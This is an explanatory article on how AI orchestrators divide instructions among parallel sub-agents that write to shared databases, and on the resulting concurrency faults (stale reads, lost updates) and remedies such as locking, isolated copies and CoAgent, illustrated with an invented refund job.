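# Accountability when an AI orchestrator splits one instruction among sub-agents that write to shared data

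## How one instruction becomes many background tasks

An AI orchestrator is an agent or a program that divides one instruction into smaller tasks, hands them to other AI agents, called sub-agents, and combines their results. Anthropic and OpenAI, two large developers of language models, both opened hosted versions of this arrangement to outside programmers during 2026. The company runs the agents, and the customer sends an instruction and collects the result, sometimes hours later, without needing to watch the work. Meanwhile, several sub-agents may be changing the same files or the same company database with the same login. When a change turns out to be wrong, someone has to establish which part of the system made it, and some person or organisation has to answer for it. Both depend on how the orchestrator splits the work.

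### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it can describe a refund but cannot issue one. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result, and choosing again until it judges the task finished. The model acts by making a tool call, a structured request such as "look up customer 4117" or "refund charge 88310". Ordinary software, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an article by Anthropic's engineers, defines the harness as the loop that calls the model, Claude, and routes Claude's tool calls to the machinery that executes them. The harness works alongside a session and a sandbox. The session is a log of everything that has happened, and software can add entries but cannot change or delete them. The sandbox is a closed-off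 computing environment where the model runs code and edits files.

Anthropic at first put all of these into one container, an isolated package of software, so when the container failed, the session was lost. Its engineers then moved the harness and the log outside the container. A replacement harness can now read the log and continue from the last event, possibly without the person who gave the instruction noticing. That makes it practical to run tasks in the background, without the requester waiting or watching. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* recommends the service for tasks that last minutes or hours, and OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes infrastructure meant to keep agents running for days.

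OpenAI's *Agents API* and Anthropic's overview both use "agent" for a saved configuration (a model, its instructions and its tools) and call the running instance a session. In everyday usage, the agent is the running instance. The everyday sense is the one that matters when something goes wrong, because it is the running instance that writes to a database.

### From the instruction to the combined answer

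In an invented case, the refund job, a manager at a subscription company discovers a billing fault and writes to the company's AI system, "Refund the 200 customers we charged twice, correct their balances, and email each of them."

The orchestrator begins by planning. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes it as a lead agent that works out how to approach the task, does some parts itself and delegates others. Here it might fetch the list of affected customers itself and leave the refunds to sub-agents.

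The orchestrator next has to divide the job. It could have one sub-agent issue all the refunds, another correct all the balances, and a third write all the emails. Anthropic recommends dividing work by the context each agent needs instead of by the type of work. For the refund job, that suggests batches of customers, because the agent that refunds a customer already has the amount to deduct from the balance and mention in the email. So the orchestrator splits the list into four batches of 50.

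It then writes each sub-agent a message with the batch, the steps and the form of the report it expects, and dispatches all four sub-agents at once, which is called a fan-out. Each sub-agent starts with its own context, the text a model can take into account when choosing its next action. This context does not automatically include the manager's conversation with the orchestrator. If the manager mentioned in passing that some customers hold more than one subscription, and the orchestrator left that out of its messages, the sub-agents have to discover this or work without it.

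The four sub-agents work in parallel, and none of them has access to the others' tool calls. For each line in its batch, a sub-agent looks up the charge, refunds it, writes a new balance and sends an email. When it finishes the batch, it sends the orchestrator a short report, such as "50 refunds issued, 50 balances corrected, 50 emails sent". The orchestrator merges the four reports into one answer for the manager.

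That answer may be a single sentence summarising 600 separate actions: 200 refunds, 200 balance corrections and 200 emails. It is deliberately short, to keep the orchestrator's context free for the overall task. However, Anthropic calls the orchestrator an information bottleneck in this design, because one sub-agent's discovery has to pass through it to reach another, and critical details often disappear into summaries after several handoffs. A sub-agent that noticed something odd about one customer would have to judge it worth reporting, and the orchestrator would have to recognise whose work it affected.

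### Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, was still in beta in late 2026. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced the orchestration of several agents as a public beta in May, and *Multiagent orchestration*, part of the service's technical documentation, describes the current rules. All agents in a session share one sandbox, one filesystem and one set of vault credentials (the passwords and access keys the service stores for them). Each agent has its own thread, a separate stream of events with its own conversation history. One sub-agent can therefore rewrite a file that another read a minute earlier, and the second agent's history will not show the change.

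The service offers two ways of handing out work, which differ in who decides the next step. In delegation, the main agent gives a sub-agent a task, reads its report and decides the next step itself. The sub-agent's thread stays open and keeps its earlier turns, so the main agent can ask follow-up questions. A sub-agent cannot delegate in turn, and a session can hold at most 25 child threads at a time, including idle ones.

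In a workflow run, the model writes a program that the server executes in the background. The program starts many agents in phases, passes results between them and combines the results, while the main agent talks to the user or ends its turn. The main agent cannot send follow-up messages to the agents in the run, and their threads do not count towards the limit of 25. Releasebot's *Claude Developer Platform Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a feed that copies Anthropic's release notes, dates the feature to 9 October 2026. The model determines whether and when to start a run, with no approval step beforehand.

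Anthropic had already built this technique, which it calls dynamic workflows, into a separate product, the programming tool Claude Code. In that tool's documentation, Anthropic distinguishes workflows from delegation by where the plan is kept. Under delegation, the plan is in the model's context, and the model revises it turn by turn. Under a workflow, a script holds the loop, the branching and the intermediate results, and only the final answer reaches the model's context. For someone who later has to reconstruct a failure, the advantage of a script is that they can read the plan in one place, whereas a plan that a model revised over forty turns is scattered through a log. The drawback is that a script does only what its author foresaw. A model that reads four reports might notice that the same customer appears in two of them, but a program will detect this only if the model thought to include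 that check.

Developers can restrict what a sub-agent can do by defining it in advance with its own model, instructions and tools. They can define up to 20 agents for delegation and another 20 for workflows. The main agent or a workflow can also create an agent that wasn't defined in advance, which Anthropic calls an inline agent. Inline agents receive the same tools and connections to outside services as the main agent. Delegation, workflow runs and inline agents are all on by default in the latest version of the setting. A company that wants its email-writing sub-agent to have no access to the billing system must therefore define that agent in advance with a narrower set of tools, and switch off inline agents for both delegation and workflows.

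### OpenAI's Agents API

OpenAI released its counterpart, the Agents API, in public beta on 10 September 2026. The API lets a customer's software start and direct agents, and it runs on the harness OpenAI built for Codex, its programming agent. The customer can turn on sub-agents with one setting when creating a session. According to OpenAI's guide, the harness then gives the main agent tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt sub-agents. By default, up to six sub-agents can run alongside the main agent, and the customer can change this limit.

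The sharing pattern resembles Anthropic's. If the session has an environment, meaning a sandbox or another computer where the agents can work, the main agent and the sub-agents share its filesystem; creating a sub-agent does not create another environment. Each sub-agent has its own context but inherits the tools that the developer connected through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services), along with the credentials for those tools.

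The one exception is that sub-agents in the Agents API do not support function tools, which the customer's own application runs when the model calls them. If a company built its refund command as a function tool, only the main agent could issue refunds. The sub-agents could issue them too if the company offered the same command through an MCP server.

OpenAI's guide recommends sub-agents for independent tasks, such as reviewing separate documents, and advises developers to keep short or dependent steps in the main agent. It adds that agents editing the same files "must coordinate their changes", but it gives no limit on nesting. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that Codex allows one level of nesting by default. It advises against raising this limit without a specific need, because a broad instruction can then lead sub-agents to repeatedly start more sub-agents. The Responses API, a separate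 OpenAI product, has a similarly named beta feature in which, according to OpenAI, a root agent can spawn a tree of sub-agents.

A shared sandbox is a design choice. H Company, which offers a hosted service of the same type in preview, gives every sub-agent its own environment and runs it in its own session, isolated from the others. This prevents sub-agents from overwriting each other's working files. It would do little to protect the data in the refund job, because all four agents would still have access to the same billing database, which is outside every sandbox.

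### Why developers fan out, and what it costs

The obvious reason to split the job is speed. If each customer takes one minute, a single agent needs 200 minutes for the refund job, while four sub-agents need 50 minutes plus the time for planning and combining. The job ends only when the slowest batch is finished, so it runs four times faster only if the batches are equally hard and the overhead is negligible. There is little published evidence on real gains. OpenAI's launch post quotes the chief technology officer of Ciridae, a customer, who credits the new interface with a fourfold reduction in latency. The testimonial describes no method and compares the interface with Ciridae's older arrangement of sub-agents, so the figure does not show how much faster several agents are than one.

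The other attraction is that each sub-agent has its own context. An agent that worked through all 200 customers alone would accumulate the results of at least 600 tool calls. As a session approaches the maximum context length, the harness has to condense or drop earlier material, and Anthropic's engineers concede that it is difficult to know in advance which details will matter later. A sub-agent with 50 customers accumulates a quarter as much material. Separate contexts also let developers mix models. Anthropic reports that the writing service Spiral uses a small model, Haiku, to receive requests and sub-agents on a larger one, Opus, to draft the text.

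Many of the two companies' examples mainly involve reading. Anthropic says Netflix analyses the logs of hundreds of software builds in parallel batches to find recurring faults. Other examples review contracts, compare release notes or check code for security problems. Agents can read the same log without interfering with each other. One example in the Claude Code documentation, the migration of many files, does involve parallel editing, but each agent works in an isolated copy so that the edits do not conflict. The refund job has no isolated copy to work in. It changes live records and sends out money and emails, so it is a harder test of the design than most of the advertised cases.

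Fan-out uses extra tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure and bill what a model reads and writes. Each sub-agent has to read its own instructions and tool descriptions, work out how to approach the task, and write a report that another model then reads. If the instructions and a description of the billing database come to 10,000 tokens, four sub-agents read 40,000 before the first refund, not counting the tokens the orchestrator uses for planning.

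OpenAI states that Codex runs with sub-agents use more tokens than comparable single-agent runs. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, relays Anthropic's warning that dynamic workflows in Claude Code can use substantially more tokens than an ordinary session. Neither statement includes a multiple, so developers have to measure the difference on their own jobs. Claude Code can avoid some of the duplication because sub-agents with the same model, tools and settings can reuse a stored version of their shared opening text. The harness briefly holds the other sub-agents back until the first one begins to respond. Managed Agents lets a developer set a session budget, and a workflow run pauses when spending reaches it.

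### The refund job in detail

Codex has an experimental function close to what the manager wants. It reads a table, starts one sub-agent for each row, waits until all have finished and exports the combined results. Each sub-agent must report exactly once, and if one stops without reporting, Codex marks its row with an error. This is reasonable for a review of 200 documents, because an error means that a document still needs a review. For a refund, the error is less informative, since the sub-agent may have stopped before or just after sending the money.

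The invented company uses four sub-agents with 50 rows each, which is within the default limits of both hosted services. All four work on one billing database, which holds every charge and one balance per customer account. They use the same credential to reach the database and the payment service behind it. The manager gives the instruction at the end of the afternoon and expects to read a summary in the morning.

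The list has 200 rows but only 199 customers, because the billing system exports one row per subscription and Ms Lind has two. The manager assumed that each row was a different customer. The company charged Ms Lind twice for each subscription, one at $20 a month and the other at $30, so it owes her two refunds totaling $50. Her subscriptions are on row 31, in the first sub-agent's batch, and row 147, in the third's. Her account has a single balance, which shows $100 in charges for the month and should show $50 after both refunds. The first and third sub-agents will both change that balance, possibly within the same few seconds, and neither has been told about the other.

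If the balance is wrong the next morning, one of the two sub-agents wrote the wrong number. But both may have followed their instructions exactly, and the cause may be how the orchestrator drew up the batches. Anthropic advertises that developers can trace in its console which agent did what and in what order. The database, however, received every change under the same credential.

The number of times each effect happened is also unclear. Anthropic's service retries automatically when a thread meets a transient error, according to the list of events in its *Reference*, and a summary that reports 200 refunds does not show whether the payment service carried out 200 or 201.

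Ms Lind wants to know who is accountable for the mistake. The manager wrote a one-sentence instruction and went home. A developer chose the tools and left the defaults unchanged, the company deployed the system under its own name, and the provider's harness ran it overnight.

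## How sub-agents that each work correctly can leave shared data wrong

If both sub-agents did as they were told and Ms Lind's balance is still wrong, the fault lies in the order in which their reads and writes reached the database. Database engineers have dealt with such faults for decades through concurrency control. The problem recurs with AI agents, with the important difference that an agent may spend seconds or minutes reasoning between reading a record and changing it.

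### Reads and two kinds of write

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts tool calls by what they do to shared state. A read returns a value and changes nothing. A blind write sets a value that does not depend on the previous one, as when an agent overwrites a setting or deletes an entry. A read-modify-write builds on the previous value, as when an agent appends a line to a list. The two kinds of write usually differ when repeated. Deleting the same entry twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but appending the same line twice leaves two lines.

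In the refund job, a sub-agent that sets a customer's status to "refunded" makes a blind write. For the balance correction, the manager wants a read-modify-write that takes $20 off whatever the balance is. But a sub-agent whose tools can only read and set a balance needs two calls. The first returns 100, the model subtracts 20, and the second sets the balance to 80. The database receives a blind write, with no indication that 80 is right only while the balance is still 100. If a tool accepted the amount to subtract, the database would do the subtraction, and two such subtractions would give the right balance in either order.

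### Stale reads and lost updates

When an agent reads a record, the value stays in its context. Lyu and colleagues point out that the agent keeps treating that value as current in every later step, even after another agent has changed the record. It learns of the change only if it reads the record again or the software around it notifies it. An outdated value that an agent still relies on in this way is called a stale read.

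*Position*, a 2026 paper by Yang, Li and colleagues for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives an example from programming. One agent reads a file of helper functions and starts writing code that calls one of them. Meanwhile, another agent renames that function. The first agent then saves code that calls the old name, so the program is broken even though each agent did its own task correctly.

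A lost update happens when two agents write to the same record and the later write erases the earlier one, because the later agent started from the old value. Suppose sub-agent 1 handles Ms Lind's $20 subscription, on row 31, and sub-agent 3 handles her $30 subscription, on row 147.

| Step | Action | Balance in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sub-agent 1 reads the balance | $100 |
| 2 | Sub-agent 3 reads the balance | $100 |
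| 3 | Sub-agent 1 subtracts 20 and writes 80 | $80 |
| 4 | Sub-agent 3 subtracts 30 and writes 70 | $70 |

The correct balance is $50, but sub-agent 1's correction is lost. If steps 3 and 4 happen in the opposite order, the account ends at $80 and sub-agent 3's correction is lost instead. The same error can happen with addition. If the company recorded refunds as credit, two sub-agents that both read $100 and added $30 and $20 would write $130 and $120, when the correct figure is $150.

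Neither sub-agent can discover the loss by checking its own work. If each reads the balance again straight after writing, sub-agent 1 finds 80 and sub-agent 3 finds 70, as each expects. The database accepted both writes without an error, so the orchestrator receives two truthful reports that the balance is corrected. But the payment service has sent Ms Lind $50, and her account reflects only $30 of it. No single step in the table is a mistake, which makes it hard to name one cause.

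### How long inference widens the interval

Ordinary programs can lose updates in the same way, but they usually read and write within milliseconds, so another program has little time to change the data in the meantime. Yang and colleagues contrast this with language models, whose inference (the computation that produces the next piece of text) takes seconds to minutes. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, therefore models an agent's operation as reading, then generating, then writing. Generating takes most of the time, and other agents can change the data throughout that phase unless the system protects the data.

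Agents also tend to read far more than they need. Lyu and colleagues observe that agents search whole code repositories and list every object in a system before they start. Any value they read can become stale, and values read at the start of a task have the most time to do so.

In the refund job, the timing of a single read can determine whether a correction is lost. At one customer a minute and in list order, sub-agent 1 reaches Ms Lind after 30 minutes and sub-agent 3 reaches her after 46. If each reads her balance on reaching her and writes the new one 20 seconds later, both corrections survive. But sub-agent 3 might start by fetching all 50 balances in one query, which is a sensible way to save tool calls. When it reaches Ms Lind, it still uses the original balance of $100, which sub-agent 1 has already corrected. Sub-agent 3 then writes $70, overwriting the $20 correction.

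Adding agents also increases the number of pairs that can conflict. Suppose each pair has a 1% chance of a conflict, independently of the other pairs. Four agents form 6 pairs, so the chance of at least one conflict is about 6%. Twenty-five agents, Anthropic's limit for delegation, form 300 pairs, which raises the chance to about 95%. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that conflict becomes almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model is. This holds only if the chance per pair stays the same, and an orchestrator can lower that chance by giving each additional agent its own customers.

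### The canary that copied a faulty image

Lyu and colleagues recorded a case of stale reads on a live Kubernetes cluster. Kubernetes runs applications across a group of machines. Each part of an application has a deployment, an entry that specifies which image (a packaged version of the program) the machines should run. A faulty update had set the wrong image for three deployments (geo, profile and reservation).

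Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the right image. This task came from AIOpsLab, Microsoft Research's benchmark for agents that maintain cloud systems. The researchers designed Agent B's task to collide with A's. B had to prepare a canary release, a trial copy of geo that would later receive a small share of the live traffic. It was told to read which image geo was running and create a new deployment, geo-canary, with the same image.

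Agent A listed the deployments and found the three with the wrong image. At 4.5 seconds, agent B read geo's image, which was still the faulty one, and at 6.1 seconds it created geo-canary with that image. At 8.2 seconds, A restored the right image on its three deployments. Both agents reported success, but geo-canary still had the faulty image. It was not yet running any copies, so it would trigger no alarm until the next release sent customers to it.

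Running the agents one after the other would have avoided this. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had gone first, A would have found geo-canary in its list and repaired it as a fourth case. Running them at the same time was faster, though, taking 31.8 seconds compared with 50.2 in sequence.

The agents never wrote to the same object. A changed geo, profile and reservation, while B created geo-canary. A rule that each agent write only to its own objects, such as the separate sets of files recommended for Claude Code's agent teams, would have allowed this run. That rule prevents lost updates, but the problem here came from what the agents read. B relied on an image that A was about to replace, and A relied on a list that B was about to make incomplete.

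Lyu and colleagues conclude that no stronger model would have acted differently. That may go too far, because A listed the deployments again at the end, saw geo-canary, and judged it to be outside the incident. A more careful agent might have checked geo-canary's image, but it could have done so only because B had created geo-canary before A's final listing.

### Serializability and the test for conflict

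A concurrent run is serializable if its result equals that of running the agents one after another in some order. Lyu and colleagues require that every read return what the agent would have seen at its place in that order, and that every object end in the state that order would have produced. Four sub-agents can run in 24 orders, and the concurrent run needs to match only one of them. The canary run has two possible orders and matches neither. The run on Ms Lind's balance also fails, because it left $70 and either order would have left $50.

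Lyu and colleagues define the property for peer agents with separate tasks and explicitly exclude a parent's sub-agents. The property still suits the refund job, because the manager does not care which batch comes first. It suits dependent subtasks less well. If one sub-agent issued the refunds and another emailed customers the amounts, sending the emails first would also be a serial order, but a useless one. The definition also assumes that each agent would succeed if it ran alone.

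To find out before launch whether two tasks can interfere, a developer can compare what each will read and write. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of university course slides, gives the test. If R stands for the set of things a task reads and W for the set it writes, tasks A and B are independent when

W(A) ∩ (R(B) ∪ W(B)) = ∅ and W(B) ∩ (R(A) ∪ W(A)) = ∅.

Two tasks pass if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes, so two tasks that only read always pass. A task that repairs a parser and one that edits the documentation also pass if they touch different files. But if one task rewrites an interface and another reads that interface to write tests for it, they don't pass, even though they write to different files.

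For the canary, the test detects the conflict because A writes to geo and B reads it. The test also compares B's writes with A's reads. B writes to geo-canary, which did not exist when A made its list, so it counts as part of A's read set only if a developer defines that set as every deployment in the cluster, including any that appear later.

The refund job has a similar problem. If the orchestrator describes the batches by row, sub-agent 1 has rows 1 to 50, sub-agent 3 has rows 101 to 150, and the test finds no conflict. If it describes them by customer account, Ms Lind's balance appears in both write sets, and the test finds the conflict. According to the slides, a shared rule can also make tasks depend on each other even when their files differ. For example, a $5,000 limit on the month's refunds would link all four batches, and the test would detect this only if each read set included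 the running total.

Agents also choose what to read as they go, so any list of their reads drawn up beforehand is partly a guess. A very broad list avoids missed conflicts but flags harmless ones, such as when one agent scans a whole repository and another adds one line to a log file. Protocols that check or order the writes during the run can deal with some of this, but they take extra time or tokens.

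### Whether coordination failures are concurrency failures

Yang and colleagues argue from cases like these that many failures developers attribute to poor communication or coordination are concurrency failures. In one of their examples, an agent sends out a plan, another sends a correction, and a third starts work before the correction arrives. This has the structure of a stale read, except that the outdated information is in a message instead of a record. Yang and colleagues limit the claim to systems in which agents read or change shared state during long inference, and accept that agents with separate inputs face less risk.

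Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, ran several programming agents at the same time. As Yang and colleagues report the results, agents with isolated copies of the code scored 63.3%, agents without isolation scored 55.5%, and a single agent scored 57.2%. Sharing a workspace therefore cancelled the benefit of having more agents. However, the isolated copies came with checks before merging, which may also catch ordinary programming errors, so concurrency may not explain the whole gap of 7.8 points.

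Another of their figures is much weaker support. It comes from a study of why multi-agent systems fail, in which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined more than 200 runs of seven systems. They sorted the failures into 14 types, a scheme they call MAST. In the April 2025 version, 41.77% of the failures concern the specification or design of the system, 21.30% concern the checking of results, and 36.94% fall under "inter-agent misalignment". Yang and colleagues list this last share among failures attributable to concurrency and give stale reads and inconsistent state as its root. The category consists of six types:

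| Type of misalignment | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| The agent's action does not match its reasoning | 13.98% |
| The agent proceeds on a wrong assumption instead of asking | 11.65% |
| The agents drift away from the task | 7.15% |
| The conversation restarts unexpectedly | 2.33% |
| An agent withholds important information | 1.66% |
| An agent ignores another agent's input | 0.17% |

None of these is a stale read or a lost update. The two largest make up about 70% of the category, and an agent working alone could commit either. A stale read could have caused some of the wrong assumptions, but only if another agent had changed something in the meantime, which requires agents whose work overlaps.

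Most of the seven systems show little sign of this. Cemri and colleagues describe MetaGPT as an assembly line and ChatDev as a sequence of phases such as design, coding and testing. Lyu and colleagues name MetaGPT among the systems that run one agent at a time. In a failed AppWorld run, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read that the username must be a phone number but did not tell the supervisor, and the login kept failing. The agents were taking turns, and nothing had changed between messages.

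HyperAgent may be an exception. *HyperAgent* (Phan et al., 2024) describes a message queue designed to let several agents search, edit and test code in parallel, but the agents may not have overlapped in the runs Cemri and colleagues studied. Even if they did overlap, the main failures in HyperAgent's runs were repeated steps and incorrect verification, which are both outside the misalignment category.

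The 36.94% figure therefore does not measure concurrency failures. Lyu and colleagues similarly stretch the study when they cite it for agents that act on the same resource unaware of each other, which is not one of the 14 types. By contrast, Khan concludes that concurrency faults are largely missing from such taxonomies because current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared state. Yang and colleagues' use of the figure is hard to reconcile with their own statement that current evaluations cannot distinguish capability failures from concurrency failures.

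No one knows how often these faults occur in practice. They do occur in released software, since Khan reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance. In Khan's experiments with language models, stale values affected 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three kinds of work, but Khan engineered the 1% and 100% cases and does not offer them as estimates of frequency. Lyu and colleagues found that agents without any coordination reached a correct result in only 13% of trials. They built all ten pairs of tasks to conflict, so the figure indicates how badly uncoordinated agents do when they depend on the same data, not how often such conflicts arise in practice.

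A developer can learn more about a particular job by running its subtasks one after another on test data and comparing the results. In the refund job, Ms Lind's balance would then be $50. She would probably still receive two emails, one about $20 and one about $30, because the orchestrator put her subscriptions in different batches. Changing the order of the sub-agents would not fix that. The developer would have to repeat the comparison several times because timing and the models' choices vary between runs.

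## Ordering, isolating and undoing writes

Running the four sub-agents one after another would give Ms Lind the right balance, but the refund job would take 200 minutes instead of 50. Engineers have several ways to keep most of the speed of running agents in parallel while preventing them from spoiling each other's writes. The simplest methods restrict which data each agent may write and require little beyond planning. Stronger methods track every read and write while the agents run.

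### One writer and many readers

Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argued against parallel sub-agents altogether in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). Yan imagines an orchestrator asked for a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One sub-agent builds the background and another builds the bird, but neither sees the other's work, so the two parts have different visual styles. Yan argues that every action involves unstated decisions, and that agents working separately make decisions that conflict. Yan recommends using a single agent that does everything in sequence, with a second model to condense its history when that grows too long.

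Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, softened the position. Cognition now uses several agents on one task as long as only one of them writes. A separate agent reviews Devin's code and finds two bugs per proposed change on average, about 58% of them severe. Yan still sees little real use of parallel writers, but Devin can go beyond a single writer by acting as a manager that hands parts of a large task to child Devins. Yan reports that managers wrongly assume they share state with their children, and that a child does not by default send back messages meant for its siblings. These are a vendor's observations about its own product, and Yan gives no figures comparing one writer with several on the same job.

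In the refund job, the four sub-agents could look up charges and work out amounts while a fifth agent made all the changes. If the changes take 10 of the 60 seconds per customer, the four sub-agents need about 42 minutes and the writer about 33, so the writer can keep pace. But a single writer does not prevent errors from stale reads. If sub-agent 1 tells it to set the balance to 80 and sub-agent 3 tells it to set the balance to 70, the writer carries out both and Ms Lind's account is still wrong. The sub-agents have to send the amounts to subtract, or the writer has to reread the balance before each change.

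### Dividing the records among agents

Several agents can write safely at the same time if each has its own records. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* warns that two agents editing the same file overwrite each other's work, and tells users to give each agent a different set of files. Claude Code uses a file lock to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but which files each agent edits depends on how the user or the lead agent splits the work.

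This is the simplest remedy for the refund job. The orchestrator sorts the list by customer account before splitting it into batches, so both of Ms Lind's rows go to the same sub-agent. That sub-agent makes the two corrections in turn, with the first in its context when it makes the second, and can send her one email instead of two. The batches may be slightly uneven.

The method works only if the orchestrator knows in advance what each agent will write, and Lyu and colleagues think this is often impossible. It also does nothing about reads, and the canary release ended up with a faulty image because of a read. No way of sorting the list helps with data that all four batches share, such as the running total counted against a monthly refund limit.

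### Separate copies merged at the end

Programmers have long avoided overwriting each other's work by editing separate copies and merging them later. Geng and Neubig's CAID system, described in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, applies this to AI agents. A manager agent works out how the parts of a program depend on each other, and assigns a part only when everything it depends on is finished. Each engineer agent edits its own copy of the code, tests its changes and submits them. The manager then merges them into the main version with Git, the standard version-control software. If the merge produces a conflict, the engineer that submitted the changes fetches the latest main version, resolves the conflict and resubmits.

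Geng and Neubig compared three arrangements on two benchmarks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. In PaperBench, agents write code to reproduce the main contributions of a research paper, and a language model grades the code. In Commit0-Lite, they write Python libraries that must pass a set of tests.

| Arrangement | PaperBench score | Commit0-Lite score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.2% | 53.1% |
| Several agents in one shared workspace | 55.5% | 56.1% |
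| Several agents with separate copies | 63.3% | 59.1% |

The middle row shows how well the engineers did in a shared workspace when the manager told them to keep to different files. They did worse than a single agent on PaperBench but better on Commit0-Lite, probably because a library's files and dependencies are visible from the start, whereas on PaperBench the manager has to infer a plan from the paper. The harm from sharing a workspace thus seems to depend on how well the manager can divide the work beforehand.

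Separate copies scored higher on both benchmarks, but the 3-point lead on Commit0-Lite is hard to rely on because scores can vary widely between runs. Two CAID runs on the same Commit0-Lite library passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests. The weaker run scored lower because the manager never assigned a file that many others depended on.

CAID improved the results but took longer. On PaperBench, two engineers took 2,080 seconds, compared with 1,804 for one agent, and cost about twice as much. On Commit0-Lite, four engineers took more than twice as long as one agent and cost over four times as much. The engineers work in parallel, but merging and testing happen one submission at a time. The extra spending alone does not explain the better scores, since doubling a single agent's step limit barely helped and sometimes hurt.

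A merge also misses some conflicts. Git compares text, so it can merge a change that renames a function in one file with a change that calls the old name in another. CAID relies on tests to catch such errors, but few business databases have an equivalent test suite.

The larger obstacle is that many systems can't be usefully copied. The company could copy its billing database for each sub-agent, and a merge program built to handle amounts could combine a $20 subtraction in one copy with a $30 subtraction in another. But a copy of the payment service can't send money, so sub-agents have to issue refunds in the live service, where they take effect before any merge.

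### Two-phase locking

When agents have to share live data, a database can make them wait for each other. Under two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock on a record before reading it and an exclusive lock before changing it. Several agents can hold shared locks on the same record, but an exclusive lock blocks all other locks on it. Each agent keeps all its locks until it commits, when its changes become final, so the result is always serializable.

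The database must keep the balance locked between tool calls, because otherwise both sub-agents can still read $100 and then overwrite each other. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested locks that lasted only for each tool call, with four agents cancelling and modifying the same orders. An average of 4.9 conflicts per run got through, compared with 5.0 without any locks.

Holding locks while a model reasons can cause a deadlock, in which transactions block each other and none can continue. Suppose each sub-agent's whole batch is one transaction, a group of reads and writes that the database treats as a unit. Sub-agent 3 fetches all its balances at the start, so it holds a shared lock on Ms Lind's account from then on. Sub-agent 1 reads her balance after 30 minutes but can't change it until sub-agent 3 releases its lock. After 46 minutes, sub-agent 3 reaches her row and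 can't change it either, because sub-agent 1 also holds a shared lock.

The usual way to break a deadlock is to pick one agent as the victim, reverse its changes, and restart it. Sub-agent 3 has already refunded and emailed 46 customers. If it is the victim, the database can restore their balances but cannot take back the money or the emails.

Smaller transactions reduce the damage. Yang and colleagues note that small transactions conflict for a shorter time but add overhead, while large ones lose more work each time they are reversed. If each customer is a separate transaction, a sub-agent has to read the balance when it reaches that customer, and it holds the lock for about a minute. A deadlock then undoes only one customer's work. However, the company no longer has any guarantee that what a sub-agent read at the start of its batch still holds at the end.

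### Optimistic control

Optimistic concurrency control lets agents proceed without locks and checks for conflicts afterwards. The system records what each agent reads and keeps its writes in a private buffer. Before the agent commits, the system checks whether anything the agent read has since changed. If nothing has changed, the system applies the writes together; otherwise it discards them and the agent starts again.

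In Ms Lind's case, sub-agent 1 would commit a balance of $80. Sub-agent 3 would then fail the check because the $100 it read is out of date. On its second attempt, it would read $80 and write $50. A developer can get a limited form of this protection by changing one tool so that it sets the balance to $70 only if the balance is still $100, and otherwise returns an error.

The method suits data that agents rarely change at the same time. When agents compete for the same record, most of their work is wasted. Mohammadi and colleagues ran a version of their test with real model calls and counted three rejected commits per run with four agents and seven with eight, which suggests that only one agent's first commit succeeded in each run.

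The private buffer is a problem for agents that act on the outside world. An agent repairing a computer cluster has to see the effect of one change before choosing the next, so it can't hold its changes in a buffer until the end. Similarly, a sub-agent quoting the payment service's reference number in an email needs the refund to have happened first.

### CoAgent's fixed order and notices

Locking and optimistic control both treat an agent as an ordinary program, which cannot tell whether a change in the data matters to it. A language model often can. If another agent adds a line to a log file that the model has read, the model can recognise that its plan still holds. And if a change does matter, the model can redo the few actions that depended on it. Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent around this ability. It is a layer of software through which every tool call passes, and each tool declares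 in advance what it reads and writes. The protocol works as follows:

1. Before the agents start, CoAgent puts them in a fixed order. The final result has to match a run in that order.
2. When an agent reads something, CoAgent shows it the writes that earlier agents have made so far and hides those of later agents.
3. When an agent writes something, the change normally takes effect immediately.
4. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent sends the later agent a notice with the new value. The later agent decides whether its plan is affected, and repairs only the actions that relied on the old value.
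5. If an earlier agent's write arrives after a later agent has written to the same object, CoAgent reverses the later write where necessary and restores the right order.

CoAgent's fixed order prevents endless loops because notices go only from earlier agents to later ones. Suppose one agent sets x to half of y while another sets y to half of x. If each received a notice whenever the other wrote, they would keep halving the values forever. Under CoAgent, the first agent sets x once, the second adjusts y in response, and both stop.

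Step 5 works only if CoAgent can reverse a write, so each tool that changes something has three parts. The first saves whatever a reversal would need, the second makes the change, and the third can restore the earlier state. For a command that deletes a database, the first part saves a full copy, because nothing could reconstruct the contents afterwards. CoAgent clears the saved material when the agent commits at the end of its task, so it can't use this method to reverse the agent's writes after that.

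In the refund job, CoAgent might put the sub-agents in numerical order. As before, sub-agents 1 and 3 both read Ms Lind's balance as $100, then sub-agent 1 writes $80 and sub-agent 3 writes $70. Sub-agent 1's write triggers a notice to sub-agent 3, which may not receive it until the result of its own write comes back. Sub-agent 3 then has to recognise that it subtracted $30 from an outdated figure and correct the balance to $50. If it has already finished its batch, CoAgent reopens it.

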